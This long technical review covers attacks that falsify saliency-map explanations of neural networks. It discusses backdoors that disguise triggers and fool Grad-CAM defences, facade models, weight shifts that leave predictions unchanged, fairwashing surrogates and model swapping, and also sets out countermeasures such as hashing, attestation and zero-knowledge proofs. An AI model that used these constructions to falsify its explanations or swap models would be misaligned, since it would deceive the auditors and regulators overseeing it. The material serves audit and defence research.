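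Full disguise has a weakness that the numbers do not measure. If the network labels a dog as an automobile and the map highlights the dog's head, a person who looks at both will notice that something is wrong. The disguise works best against a check that only tests whether the map highlights a trigger.

Noppel and colleagues say that full disguise would be pointless for malware, because the map would list malicious features next to a verdict of "harmless". So they used a distraction to attack a network that detects malicious Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses that rarely occur in apps. An attacker can add these without affecting how the app runs, and the addresses don't have to be real, because the detector inspects the app's files without running it. With the addresses added, the detector classified all malicious apps as harmless, and the ten highest-scoring features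 were almost always the ten that the attacker had chosen, which are common in harmless apps. Without the trigger, the tampered detector caught 81 percent of malware, up from 70 percent before the attack, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

### Defences that look for the trigger in the map

The defences SentiNet and Februus rely on Grad-CAM to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the regions that the map highlights and pastes them onto clean images. If the model's prediction then changes for many of those images, the cut-out probably contains a trigger. Februus removes the highlighted region and uses another network to fill the gap with plausible content.

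SentiNet and Februus both worked well against an ordinary backdoor and failed against full disguise. With the ordinary backdoor, the region that SentiNet cut out overlapped with the trigger by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier using SentiNet's measurements told triggered from clean images with at least 99 percent accuracy. With full disguise, the overlap was below 0.01 and the classifier reached at most 65 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Februus reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100 to 6.3 percent, but the fully disguised one still succeeded on at least 99.9 percent of images.

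Comparing several kinds of map works better, as it did with some of Heo and colleagues' networks. A backdoor trained to mislead one method often did not mislead the others, apart from some transfer between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. However, Noppel and colleagues also trained a network that misled all three methods at once and still changed the prediction for every triggered image. The loss of accuracy is hard to estimate, since the reported accuracies on ordinary images range from 87 to 96 percent and some are higher than the original network's. Noppel and colleagues doubt that an attacker could feasibly cover every possible method. That helps somewhat if an auditor keeps her choice of method secret, but SentiNet and Februus are publicly known to use Grad-CAM.

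Heo and colleagues left open whether SmoothGrad resists an attacker who trains against it. Noppel and colleagues found that SmoothGrad only slightly weakened a backdoor designed for plain gradients. When they put SmoothGrad itself into the penalty, the distraction matched its target almost perfectly (a difference of 0.012) and changed every prediction, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two points.

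### Later replications and detection

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) reproduces all three scenarios on CIFAR-10 and photographs of traffic signs. In the two scenarios that change the prediction, the attack succeeded on every triggered image. The paper also proposes a way to repair networks attacked this way.

Newer backdoors suggest that a saliency map can miss a trigger even when the attacker is mainly trying to hide the backdoor in some other way. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, a backdoor designed to leave few traces in a network's weights. Grad-CAM maps from the backdoored network looked the same as those from a clean one. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes a backdoor that the attacker can later remove, and Grad-CAM did not consistently reveal its trigger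 either. Both tests used small image collections and judged the maps by eye, so they are weaker evidence than the SentiNet measurements. *3S-Attack* (2025) still describes Grad-CAM as an established defence against backdoors.

In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no in-depth study of how to detect backdoors that falsify explanations. They expected methods for finding ordinary backdoors, such as looking for unusual weights or activations, to work on these too, to some extent. A brief search found no detection method from 2025 or 2026 designed for these backdoors, and no test of them on a large language model.

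### Who can use a trigger

The attacker must control the training before delivery, because the false map comes from an extra term in the loss, which mislabelled training images alone would not supply. Once the model is in use, someone has to put the trigger into an input. This can be a different person, such as a malware author who has learned the ten web addresses from the detector's supplier. With a trigger like the moiré pattern, nobody has to insert it, but then the attacker cannot decide when the backdoor activates.

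A trigger-based attack suits a supplier of pretrained models or a hired training service. The customer will test the delivered model on its own data and perhaps look at some saliency maps, and both the test results and the maps will seem fine. The attacker doesn't need to know which inputs the customer will choose, and the backdoor can remain unused for months.

A backdoor is poorly suited to the developer in the income story, because his regulator will examine ordinary applicants. The model's maps for those applicants would be accurate and would show that it uses race. A trigger would help him only if he prepared the test records himself and could add it to them unnoticed.

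Fang and Choromanska also built an inverted version, in which the maps are false by default and become correct only when the trigger is present. They propose it as a way to reserve correct explanations for selected users. This version would suit the income developer better, because he could let his own engineers see the real maps while the regulator sees false ones. But the false maps would then appear on ordinary records again, where the regulator can test them.

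## Whether a fixed architecture rules the attacks out

Many AI systems build a network from a published architecture, such as VGG19 or BERT-base, and then read the learned numbers from a file. One could object that the attacks described so far would fail if the examiner insisted on a known architecture, because a forger would have nowhere to put a facade or an extra feature map.

Fixing the architecture limits the forger to Θ_A, which is Noppel and Wressnegger's notation for the set of models with architecture A. An examiner can check this fairly easily, because the architecture determines the number and dimensions of the weight arrays in the file. A VGG-16 file with an extra feature map does not match those dimensions, and standard software will normally raise an error when loading it.

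The theorem of Anders and colleagues doesn't show whether a network with architecture A can compute the function it describes, so it doesn't refute the objection that a fixed architecture rules out the attacks.

A brief search found nobody who defends this objection in full. Viering and colleagues come closest, since they admit that an altered architecture is easy to discover. But they expect similar attacks to work within the original architecture, because deep networks contain many redundant weights.

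The simplest attack by Viering and colleagues could be adapted to a fixed architecture. A forger could overwrite one of the 512 existing feature maps in VGG-16 instead of adding a 513th. He would set its filter's weights to zero and its constant term to 100, then adjust the next layer as in the original attack. Every table would keep its shape. The network would lose whatever the old feature map contributed, which may be very little if he chooses well, though Viering and colleagues did not measure this. Because a convolutional filter adds the same constant in every cell, he could make the false map show the uniform block of colour but not the smiley face.

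### Retraining keeps the architecture

The retraining attacks are the clearest evidence that a fixed architecture does not rule the attacks out. Heo and colleagues changed only the parameters of standard networks, so the altered networks would pass any check of layers and shapes. The same is true of the backdoored models that Noppel and colleagues trained. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) states that the attacker modifies weights and biases (the constant terms) but leaves the model's type and architecture alone. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists resistance to such weight changes as a property that researchers can test.

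However, a forger who can only retrain the model usually has to give up some accuracy. Wang and colleagues built the facade because retraining lost accuracy, which is the best evidence that a fixed architecture hinders a forger. But they saw this loss in preliminary experiments and give no figures.

### Would the merged model pass as BERT-large?

Fixing the architecture may not rule out the facade, even though the attack seems to alter it. The merged model is as wide as BERT-large (768 + 256 = 1,024 numbers per word), and Wang and colleagues report running it with BERT-large's code. If standard code is enough, a developer could present the model as an ordinary BERT-large.

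One problem with passing the merged model off as BERT-large is the number of layers. BERT-large has 24, while BERT-base has 12 and still has 12 after a facade is merged into it layer by layer. With the usual proportions, the merged model would have about 180 million weights, compared with about 340 million in BERT-large. Code written for BERT-large can run a 12-layer model if the user changes a setting, but an examiner who counted the layers would notice. The forger could add 12 layers that pass their input on unchanged, but those layers would consist largely of zeros.

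Layer normalisation is a more serious problem. In this step, the network takes the numbers that represent a word, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. BERT-large does this once for all 1,024 numbers. The merged model does it separately for the 768 numbers of the original network and the 256 of the facade. Suppose the original network's numbers are 1 and 3 and the facade's are 10 and 30:

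| | Original network | Facade |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 1, 3 | 10, 30 |
| Normalised separately | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Normalised together | −0.87, −0.70 | −0.09, 1.66 |

With a single normalisation across both networks, the facade's values would affect the original network's, so the merged model would no longer reproduce the original predictions. The learned scale and offset that follow can't correct this in general, because they are the same for every input while the error varies. A forger could perhaps train a facade that works with a single normalisation, but Wang and colleagues do not report trying it.

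The code Wang and colleagues released does not confirm that standard software is enough. They instruct users to install a modified version of AllenNLP, a toolkit for language models, and a separate copy of its model library from one of the researchers' accounts. The instructions include no explanation of the modifications, which could implement the split normalisation or something unrelated, such as recording gradients. According to the published description, the merged model is as wide as BERT-large but has a different architecture.

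Comparing parameter shapes would not reveal the split normalisation. Each half has its own scale and offset parameters, but together they fill tables of exactly the same size as those in BERT-large. The difference is in the code that uses them. Comparing shapes would not reveal the altered VGG19 of Lerma and Lucas either. Its added connection has no learned weights, so its weight file could be identical to that of an ordinary VGG19.

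An examiner should therefore load the weights into her own copy of the standard code instead of only comparing shapes. With Lerma and Lucas's model, this would remove the added connection and restore the original maps. With the merged text model, this would mix the two halves and probably make the predictions worse.

### Changing only the last layer

Some manipulations survive even this check and leave every probability exactly as it was. One of them needs no training. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit from the activations a(x) of the layer before it:

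S_c(x) = W_c · a(x) + b_c

W_c is the row of weights for class c, and b_c is a constant. The forger adds the same list of numbers, v, to every row:

S̃_c(x) = (W_c + v) · a(x) + b_c = S_c(x) + v · a(x)

The extra term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. It is one of the shared functions that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, but it fits into the weights the network already has. In the following example, two input features feed directly into the last layer, and v is (0, 5):

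| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row for class 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Row for class 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Logits for the input (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 7 and 5 |
| Probability of class 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Gradient of the logit for class 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |

The second feature has no effect on the prediction, but it now accounts for 71 percent of the map for class 1. With v = (−2, 5), the first feature would disappear from that map. The same kind of shift hid race in the earlier income example. If the features are race, education and working hours, the forger adds (−3, 0, 2) to both rows.

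In a deep network, the forger chooses one number for each activation in the second-to-last layer (2,048 in ResNet50 and 4,096 in VGG19) and can only use features that the network already computes. He could not, for example, exactly reproduce the shift that Lerma and Lucas used to highlight the top left corner, because VGG19 has two more layers between the cells in that corner and the logits.

In ResNet50, the effect on Grad-CAM is easy to calculate. The network averages each of its 2,048 final feature maps over a grid of 7 by 7 cells and passes the averages to the last layer. The weight that Grad-CAM gives to feature map k is therefore

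αₖ = W_ck / 49

After v is added to every class's row of weights, Grad-CAM's weight for feature map k and class c is (W_ck + vₖ) / 49. If v is large, it outweighs the original rows, and Grad-CAM shows nearly the same picture for every class. For a single photograph, the forger could draw almost any pattern, since v has 2,048 entries and the picture has only 49 cells. But the same v applies to every photograph, and each feature map responds in different places in different photographs. The forger therefore probably couldn't produce a fixed frame around the edge, but a map that emphasises grass or sky instead of the animal seems more realistic. This follows from the algebra, and how convincing such maps would look remains untested.

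Rounding also limits how large the forger can make v. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. If the shift raises the logits to around a million, adjacent stored values are about 0.06 apart, so smaller differences between classes disappear and close decisions may change.

### Which maps the change leaves alone

The last-layer change affects only maps that explain a single logit. It shifts all logits equally, so it leaves the gradients of the loss, the probabilities and the difference between any two logits unchanged. In the example, the gradient of the difference between the logits is (2, 0) before and after the change.

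An examiner who wants to keep using logits can remove the shift without knowing v by subtracting the average of all the rows from each row. In the example, both the original and the altered rows become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting the average is equivalent to explaining how far a class's logit lies above the average logit.

Ordinary training does not remove v. For one training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to row c is

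(p_c − y_c) · a(x)

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the y_c, so the changes to all the rows add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average row. A customer who trains the delivered model further will keep the shift, unless he replaces the last layer (as people often do when they adapt a network to new classes) or uses a training method that shrinks all weights over time.

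This also makes the problem less likely to arise by accident. Lerma and Lucas think it could, because the original and altered models can reach the same minimum of the loss. But a network that starts with small random rows keeps a small average row under plain gradient descent. Other training methods don't preserve the average exactly, so a large average row justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

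The last-layer change does not work on some models. A yes-or-no model with a single logit, like the bank's loan model, has no second logit to shift along with the first, so any change to its logit changes the probability. Some language models use the same table of numbers to encode input words and to score the next word, so a forger who added v to every row would also change how the model encodes its input.

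### Changing only the first layer

A forger who expects the examiner to use probabilities or losses can change the input end of the network instead, if the data allow it. The bank in Anders and colleagues' example did this. Once the tax column was included, its model had three weights both before and after the manipulation, so checking the architecture would not have revealed the change.

The same method works in a deeper network. Suppose every real record satisfies n · x = 0 for some list of numbers n. For the bank, n is (0, 0.4, −1). A unit j in the first layer computes

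zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

If the forger replaces wⱼ with wⱼ + uⱼn, where uⱼ is any number he likes, then zⱼ stays the same for every real record, and so does everything the network computes from it. But the gradient of the output F changes to

∇F̃(x) = ∇F(x) + n · Σⱼ uⱼ · ∂F/∂zⱼ

The attacker can usually make income and tax dominate the saliency map by making the numbers uⱼ large. This works whether the map is computed from logits, probabilities or losses, because the manipulated model actually responds differently to records that violate the relation.

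In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are almost always black. If black is zero, each of these pixels satisfies a relation of this kind, so the forger can set the pixel's weights to anything without changing a prediction. The plain gradient map would then highlight the corners, although gradient times input would still give those pixels a score of zero. This attack requires a network with separate weights for each pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, so a forger can't change the weights for the corners alone.

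### Fixed architecture and fixed weights

A fixed architecture therefore blocks or limits some constructions, such as the facade and the stored smiley, but a developer can still produce false maps. A separate measure is to fix the weights too, so that nobody may change them after a certain moment, called the freeze. How well each measure works depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the freeze.

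| | Only the architecture is fixed | The weights are fixed too |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before the freeze | Cannot add parts, but can retrain the network or change its first or last layer | Has the same options, because the frozen file already contains his changes |
| Intruder, after the freeze | Can replace the weights with manipulated ones of the same shape | Cannot change the model, and has to alter inputs or the surrounding software |

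Fixing the weights therefore does not hinder the developer in the income story. Nor does it hinder a supplier of pretrained models or a hired training service, because both finish their work before the customer freezes anything.

The protection from a fixed architecture depends on who chose it. A customer who orders a standard ResNet50 can compare the delivered network with the published design. But if a bank designs its own network, the regulator can only check whether the weight file matches the bank's description, so a facade that the bank included in that description from the start would pass.

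Fixed weights help against an intruder. Lerma and Lucas note that anyone with access to a model repository could carry out their kind of attack, perhaps to undermine confidence in the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists people who could rewrite a published weight file: a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the download between a mirror site and the user. The paper covers hidden behaviour in large language models, not saliency maps, but the same access would let someone change the maps. Checking the weights' shapes would not reveal such changes, but comparing the weights with the frozen ones would, provided the user can establish which weights are running.

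Weights often change slightly after the freeze for legitimate reasons, such as when companies compress a model or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Noppel and Wressnegger point to attacks on predictions that take effect only after such a change, and they consider similar attacks on explanations easy to imagine. An attack of this kind could falsify the saliency maps of the compressed model while leaving those of the frozen file intact.

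Another risk of a rule that permits small changes to the weights is that together they can have a considerable effect on the gradient. Suppose the rule limits the change to each weight in ResNet50 to 0.01. If the forger adds 0.01 to every weight in the last layer, and the 2,048 activations average 0.5, each logit rises by about 10.

### Whose access is realistic

The objection about architecture is part of a wider disagreement about which attacks on explanations could happen outside a laboratory. In Noppel and Wressnegger's table of published attacks, about half of the entries alter only the input. Wang and colleagues consider such attacks unrealistic in many practical settings. Their example is a model's developer, who has full access to its internals and wants to mislead a regulator that uses explanations to audit the model's decision on a particular input.

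People who study input attacks make the opposite complaint. According to *eXIAA*, earlier attacks on explanations have received too little attention because they are impractical, requiring access to the model, permission to change its weights or many steps of computation. *eXIAA* proposes an attack that needs only the model's predictions and saliency maps. For a photograph of a dog, the attacker finds the class that the model ranks second, such as "cat", and picks the image that the model assigns to that class with the highest confidence. The attacker then takes the highest-scoring pixels from that image's map and blends them into the dog photograph with a weight of 3 to 15 percent. This changes the photograph's saliency map, while the model still classifies it as a dog.

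The complaint in *eXIAA* covers several kinds of access. Many earlier input attacks need to read the weights but not change them. The list of earlier attacks also includes the sanity check in which researchers randomised a network's weights. Anders and colleagues point out that randomising the weights drastically changes the network's outputs and that the check was meant to test the consistency of explanations, so it provides little evidence about how practical an attack would be.

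The two sides assume different attackers. The income developer can change the weights, so the requirement that *eXIAA* treats as an obstacle doesn't hinder him. But he can't alter the records that the regulator selects, so input attacks are of little use to him unless he supplies the test data himself. An outsider can alter the data but not the weights. In the example *eXIAA* gives, a doctor receives corrupted patient data. The diagnosis is still right, but the map suggests a different cause, and the doctor may prescribe the wrong treatment. Whoever corrupts the data needs access only to the patient's file.

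Detectors of faked audio are another plausible target for outsiders, because they have to process recordings from strangers. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) shows that altering recordings can distort the detectors' explanations while leaving their classifications unchanged and the sound quality high by objective measures. Of the models tested, SpecTTTra resisted best and AST was the easiest to manipulate. The choice of architecture may therefore matter for input attacks, but freezing the architecture or the weights gives no extra protection, since the attacker changes neither.

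*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) explains why someone who controls the whole process might still prefer to tamper with the model. It covers influence scores, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Inventing scores would be the simplest way to cheat, but an auditor who can submit her own test examples would soon notice that they lack the mathematical pattern of honest scores. If the attacker instead tampers with the training, the software correctly calculates scores from a manipulated model, and the auditor can't detect this without access to the training process or its logs. The income developer is in a similar position when a regulator computes the saliency maps herself.

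An attacker who can change the weights can also falsify more explanations, though perhaps not as many as some researchers assume. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) states that attacks which modify the weights, such as those of Heo and colleagues, carry over to all the explanation methods it considers, but Heo and colleagues' own results were much less uniform. The more dependable advantage of changing the weights is that the manipulated model also produces false maps for inputs the attacker has never seen.

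## Whether the model examined is the model in use

The regulator in the income story computes her saliency map from the file the developer gives her. If he can deploy a different file without her noticing, he doesn't need to falsify any gradients. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) calls this model swapping and notes that companies can do it because they keep their models confidential. A company can predict with one model and explain with another, switch models for particular inputs, or replace the model after the audit.

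What a saliency map proves therefore depends on how the audited model relates to the one that makes the decisions.

| Situation | Model that the map describes | What the map proves about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The company deploys the same manipulated model that it submitted | The model that decides | How that model responds to tiny changes, but not which features its decisions rest on |
| The company submits a clean model and deploys another | The clean model | Nothing |
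| Someone alters the model after the audit | The model that decided until the change | Nothing about later decisions |
| One model predicts and another supplies the explanations | The explaining model | Nothing, even about the decision it accompanies |

If the company deploys the same manipulated model it submits, the regulator can at least test that model in other ways. But if the company submits a clean model in place of the one it uses, the clean model's saliency maps will be accurate and it will pass every test. Methods for detecting false gradients will find nothing, because the gradients of the submitted model have not been manipulated.

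Someone may alter the model after the audit without the developer's knowledge, by one of the routes RAND lists. Companies also update their models often, so a saliency map from January may not describe the model in use in June.

### Explaining decisions with a fairer substitute

When a company returns a decision and an explanation together, most people will assume that both come from one model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could exploit this. In their experiments, an unfair random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) makes the decisions. The company then looks for a surrogate, which is a simple, readable model that imitates the forest. Here the surrogate is a rule list, a series of if-then rules that the software tries in order until one applies. Their method, LaundryML, searches for lists with a low value of

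(1 − β)·misclassification + β·unfairness + λK

Misclassification is the share of people for whom the list and the forest disagree, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome, such as a high income for men and for women. A larger β favours fairer lists and a larger λ favours shorter ones. The search produces many lists, and the company picks the one that suits it.

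Aïvodji and colleagues first imagined a group of people who complain together and demand one explanation for all the decisions made about them. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, the researchers chose the one with the highest fidelity, which is the share of people for whom the list and the forest give the same answer.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity (%) |
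|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8 |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8 |

They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model. On the income data, gender ranked second for the forest and last for the rule list. On the recidivism data, which concerns whether offenders will commit another crime, race went from fifth to thirteenth.

The rules have a fidelity of 74.8 percent, so they give the wrong answer for about one person in four, and a group that compared notes would discover this. Someone who complains alone can't make that comparison, and the company needs only a surrogate that reproduces that person's decision. Aïvodji and colleagues took the 2,634 rejected women in the income data for whom the forest showed noticeable bias among the people most similar to them. For each woman, they searched for a rule list that fitted those similar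 people. With a high enough β, they always found one that matched the forest's decision about her and had an unfairness of zero among those people.

These fidelity figures measure how well the surrogate imitates the forest, not how much the company's service has changed. The forest still makes every decision, so a customer who compares new answers with old logs will find no difference. Noppel and Wressnegger attribute this second kind of fidelity, which is perfect, to attackers who control the whole system.

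Two years later, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on four datasets and four types of original model, including neural networks. They found logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the original, with fidelity of more than 92 percent on income data, 96 percent on bank marketing, 81 percent on recidivism and 90 percent on credit card defaults. This version comes closest to a false saliency map, because a company could present the regression's weights, which are the gradient of its logit, as a saliency map of the original model.

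Applying a surrogate to people it was not built for did not reliably expose it, and neither did waiting until the company updated its model. Surrogates matched the model about as often for new people, and one that matched a neural network on 95 percent of cases also matched three other types of model on 93 to 95 percent. Surrogates built without intent to deceive also make mistakes, and requiring a surrogate to be fair added few more.

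Aïvodji and colleagues had more success measuring how much a company could cheat. For a given fidelity, they calculated the range of unfairness among possible surrogates. If even the least unfair surrogate is about as unfair as the original, this kind of fairwashing will fail. The range was wider for the income data than for the recidivism data. The range indicates how easy the deception would be, but not whether a particular company has tried it.

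Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call fairwashing a structural risk of all explanations computed for a finished model. This claim seems too broad in the case of surrogates, because a surrogate cannot mislead a regulator who herself computes the gradients of the model that makes the decisions.

### Honest changes that alter the map

If the regulator does get the deployed model and its maps differ from those of the audited one, the company may have an innocent explanation. Many companies quantise a model before deploying it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) measured the effect on five convolutional networks of reducing the weights from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The table compares Grad-CAM maps before and after. A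 correlation of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern. The overlap is the area shared by the most highlighted fifth of each map, divided by the total area the two fifths cover.

| Network | Correlation, 8 bits | Correlation, 4 bits | Overlap, 8 bits | Overlap, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
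| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

An auditor who treated a correlation of 0.67 as proof of tampering would accuse an honest company that had quantised an EfficientNet-B0. For a DenseNet161, though, the same correlation would be very unusual. The results also vary a lot from image to image.

Rabbi and colleagues ran the same comparison with LIME, a method that doesn't use gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the overlap between LIME explanations was only 0.14, while two unrelated maps would score about 0.11 by chance. Switching to such a method therefore does not remove the problem. However, all these networks only had to tell pizza from steak or motorbikes from bicycles, and the effect could differ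 in models with more classes.

Stronger compression also changes saliency maps. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) removed 97 percent of the connections in a VGG16 network and also trained smaller networks to imitate it. They compared each compressed network's Grad-CAM maps with the original's, using only images that the compressed network labelled correctly. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern. It was 0.79 for the network with fewer connections. For the imitations, it ranged from 0.71 with half the original channels to 0.56 with an eighth of them. These networks were also less accurate overall, so their behaviour had changed as well as their maps.

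To remedy this, Park and colleagues added a penalty for maps that differ from the original network's, which raised the lowest of these similarities from 0.56 to 0.84. The penalty works much like Heo and colleagues' location penalty, except that its target is the original network's map. An auditor who finds such a term in a company's training code should therefore check what its target was before drawing conclusions.

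Retraining can change a saliency map even when the training is almost identical. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training example. On a German credit dataset, networks with similar accuracy agreed, on average, on fewer than two of their five most important features. Light fine-tuning seems to change saliency maps less. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), fine-tuned image classifiers stayed significantly closer to their originals than unrelated networks did, in a comparison that included their saliency maps.

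For newer language models, the evidence concerns the models' own explanations rather than gradient-based ones. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes a small experiment in which Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters had to name the important parts of a text. Quantisation made their answers less faithful on average, especially in the smaller models. Such answers may not reflect what happens inside a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models' gradients changed.

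Repeating the conversion is a more reliable check than comparing maps. The auditor runs the company's quantisation software on the file she examined, with the same settings and sample data, and compares the result with the deployed file. If the two are identical, quantisation accounts for the difference between the maps. But someone could still have prepared the original file so that it gives false maps only after quantisation.

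### Recording which file the auditor examined

The auditor can compare files without keeping a copy. She computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the file, and writes it in her report. Anyone who later has the deployed file can compute its hash and compare the two. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. Hashing a network such as ResNet50, whose weights take up about 100 megabytes, takes an ordinary computer around a second.

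A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the file. The auditor signs the hash with a secret key, and others check the signature with a matching public key. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool that signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files. This protects customers against someone who replaces the files on a download site. But if only the developer signs, the signature just shows that the file came from the developer.

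An auditor should record a hash that covers the weights, code, settings and input processing, because changes to the code or input processing can alter a saliency map even if the weights are unchanged.

Any change to the model file changes its hash, whether or not the change is harmful, so each quantised or updated version needs a new entry. A more serious gap is that the company can store the audited file, show its hash to anyone who asks, and use a different model to answer customers.

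### Showing which file a server runs

Some processors can report what they have loaded, a procedure called remote attestation. It works roughly as follows:

1. The auditor sends the server a new random number, so that the company cannot reuse an old report.
2. The processor hashes the software and the model as it loads them into a protected part of its memory.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the chip.
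4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in her report.

The model computes its answers in the usual way, so attestation can handle much larger models than the mathematical proofs described below. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's security. She also has to make sure that customers reach the same machine, because a company could run the audited model on one attested server for her and serve everyone else from another. The protected program can guard against this by signing every answer with a key authenticated by the attestation report, so that customers can check the signature on the decisions they receive.

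The protected program would have to compute the saliency map as well as the prediction. Otherwise, the company could still attach a map from a surrogate model.

### Proving where an explanation came from

A bank might not want to reveal its model's weights to anyone. ExpProof addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the bank show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, ties the bank to those exact weights without disclosing them. The model's architecture is public. For each applicant, the bank returns a prediction, an explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed weights. The applicant's software checks the proof.

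The explanations come from LIME, which depends on randomly altered copies of the input. A dishonest bank could keep drawing new copies until it got a flattering explanation, a problem gradient maps don't have. To prevent this, Yadav and colleagues have the bank commit to one random number in advance and the applicant send another. The sum of the two determines the copies, so neither side can choose them.

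Proofs take much longer to produce than the calculations they cover. To save time, the bank doesn't prove how it found LIME's linear model. It only proves that the model it found is close to the best possible one, which is easier to check. On a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, the standard versions of LIME had these costs at most:

- about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof
- about 0.12 seconds to check it
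- about 13 kilobytes to store it

A variant that first looks for the nearest input with the opposite prediction took almost five minutes per proof. The software also has to round the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1 percent.

This overhead would be acceptable for a loan application, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units and a few hundred weights, while ResNet50 has about 25 million. Yadav and colleagues did not test gradient maps. In principle, a proof for a plain gradient map could take less computation than one for LIME, because it has to cover one prediction and one gradient calculation instead of predictions for 300 altered copies. But someone would have to build it, and for large networks, proving even one prediction takes a lot of computation.

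### Comparing answers through an interface

If a company offers none of these guarantees, an auditor who has the audited file can still send inputs to the deployed service and compare its answers with those of the audited model. If the two models disagree on a fraction d of all inputs, the probability that n random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, as with hidden triggers.

If the company audited the income rule list but deployed the forest, the two models would disagree on 9.2 percent of people, and 32 queries would give a 95 percent chance of finding a disagreement. Wang and colleagues' original and merged film review models disagreed on 1 percent of inputs, and at that rate the same chance would require 299 queries.

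Quantisation complicates this test because it can also change a few answers. If quantising the original model changes 0.5 percent of answers and substituting another model changes 1 percent, the auditor has to estimate how often the answers differ, not just find one difference. She would need around 3,000 queries to keep the risk of mistaking one case for the other to about 5 percent in either direction.

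If the service returns only labels, matching labels reveal very little about gradients. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-class model there is another that gives the same label for every input but has almost any chosen gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. Such a model can be built from any function that has the desired gradients and stays between −5 and 5, by adding 6 wherever the original model's label is "yes" and subtracting 6 wherever it is "no". The result is positive for every "yes" and negative for every "no", so the labels match, and adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradients.

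Comparing probabilities is more informative, because two separately trained networks will rarely agree to several decimal places. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this test would not detect it. Such a substitution can make the saliency map useless as evidence, even though applicants get the same decisions from either model.

The company may also recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with the audited model. She can make this harder by collecting decisions that real applicants have already received and checking whether the audited model gives the same decisions on their records. She would need the records exactly as the company entered them, because a difference in a single column could change the decision.

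### A verified model can still be a manipulated one

These methods establish which model is running, but not whether its saliency maps accurately show what the model relies on. If the income developer manipulates his model before the audit, the auditor will record the hash of the manipulated file. The signature will then be valid, the processor will report the expected model, and every answer will match. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof has this limit, because a company can train a model to give harmless-looking explanations along with biased predictions and then commit to that model.

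One suggested remedy is a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the weights came from a particular training procedure. Somebody would still have to examine that procedure, because a proof could truthfully confirm that the developer trained the network with a penalty on the saliency score for race.

Verification still helps the regulator because any deception must then be in the model she examines, where she can look for it. It also exposes changes an intruder makes after the audit.

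### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess whether people qualify for credit as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs, for instance by tampering with training data or pretrained components. That covers intruders and dishonest suppliers. A developer who falsifies his own model's explanations is not an outsider, so rules against misleading the authorities fit his case better.

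Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe a method, such as a saliency map, or require proof that the explanation came from the model that made the decision. Aïvodji and colleagues had already criticised a similar gap in the EU's data protection law, which doesn't precisely define a valid explanation and so leaves companies room to give misleading ones.

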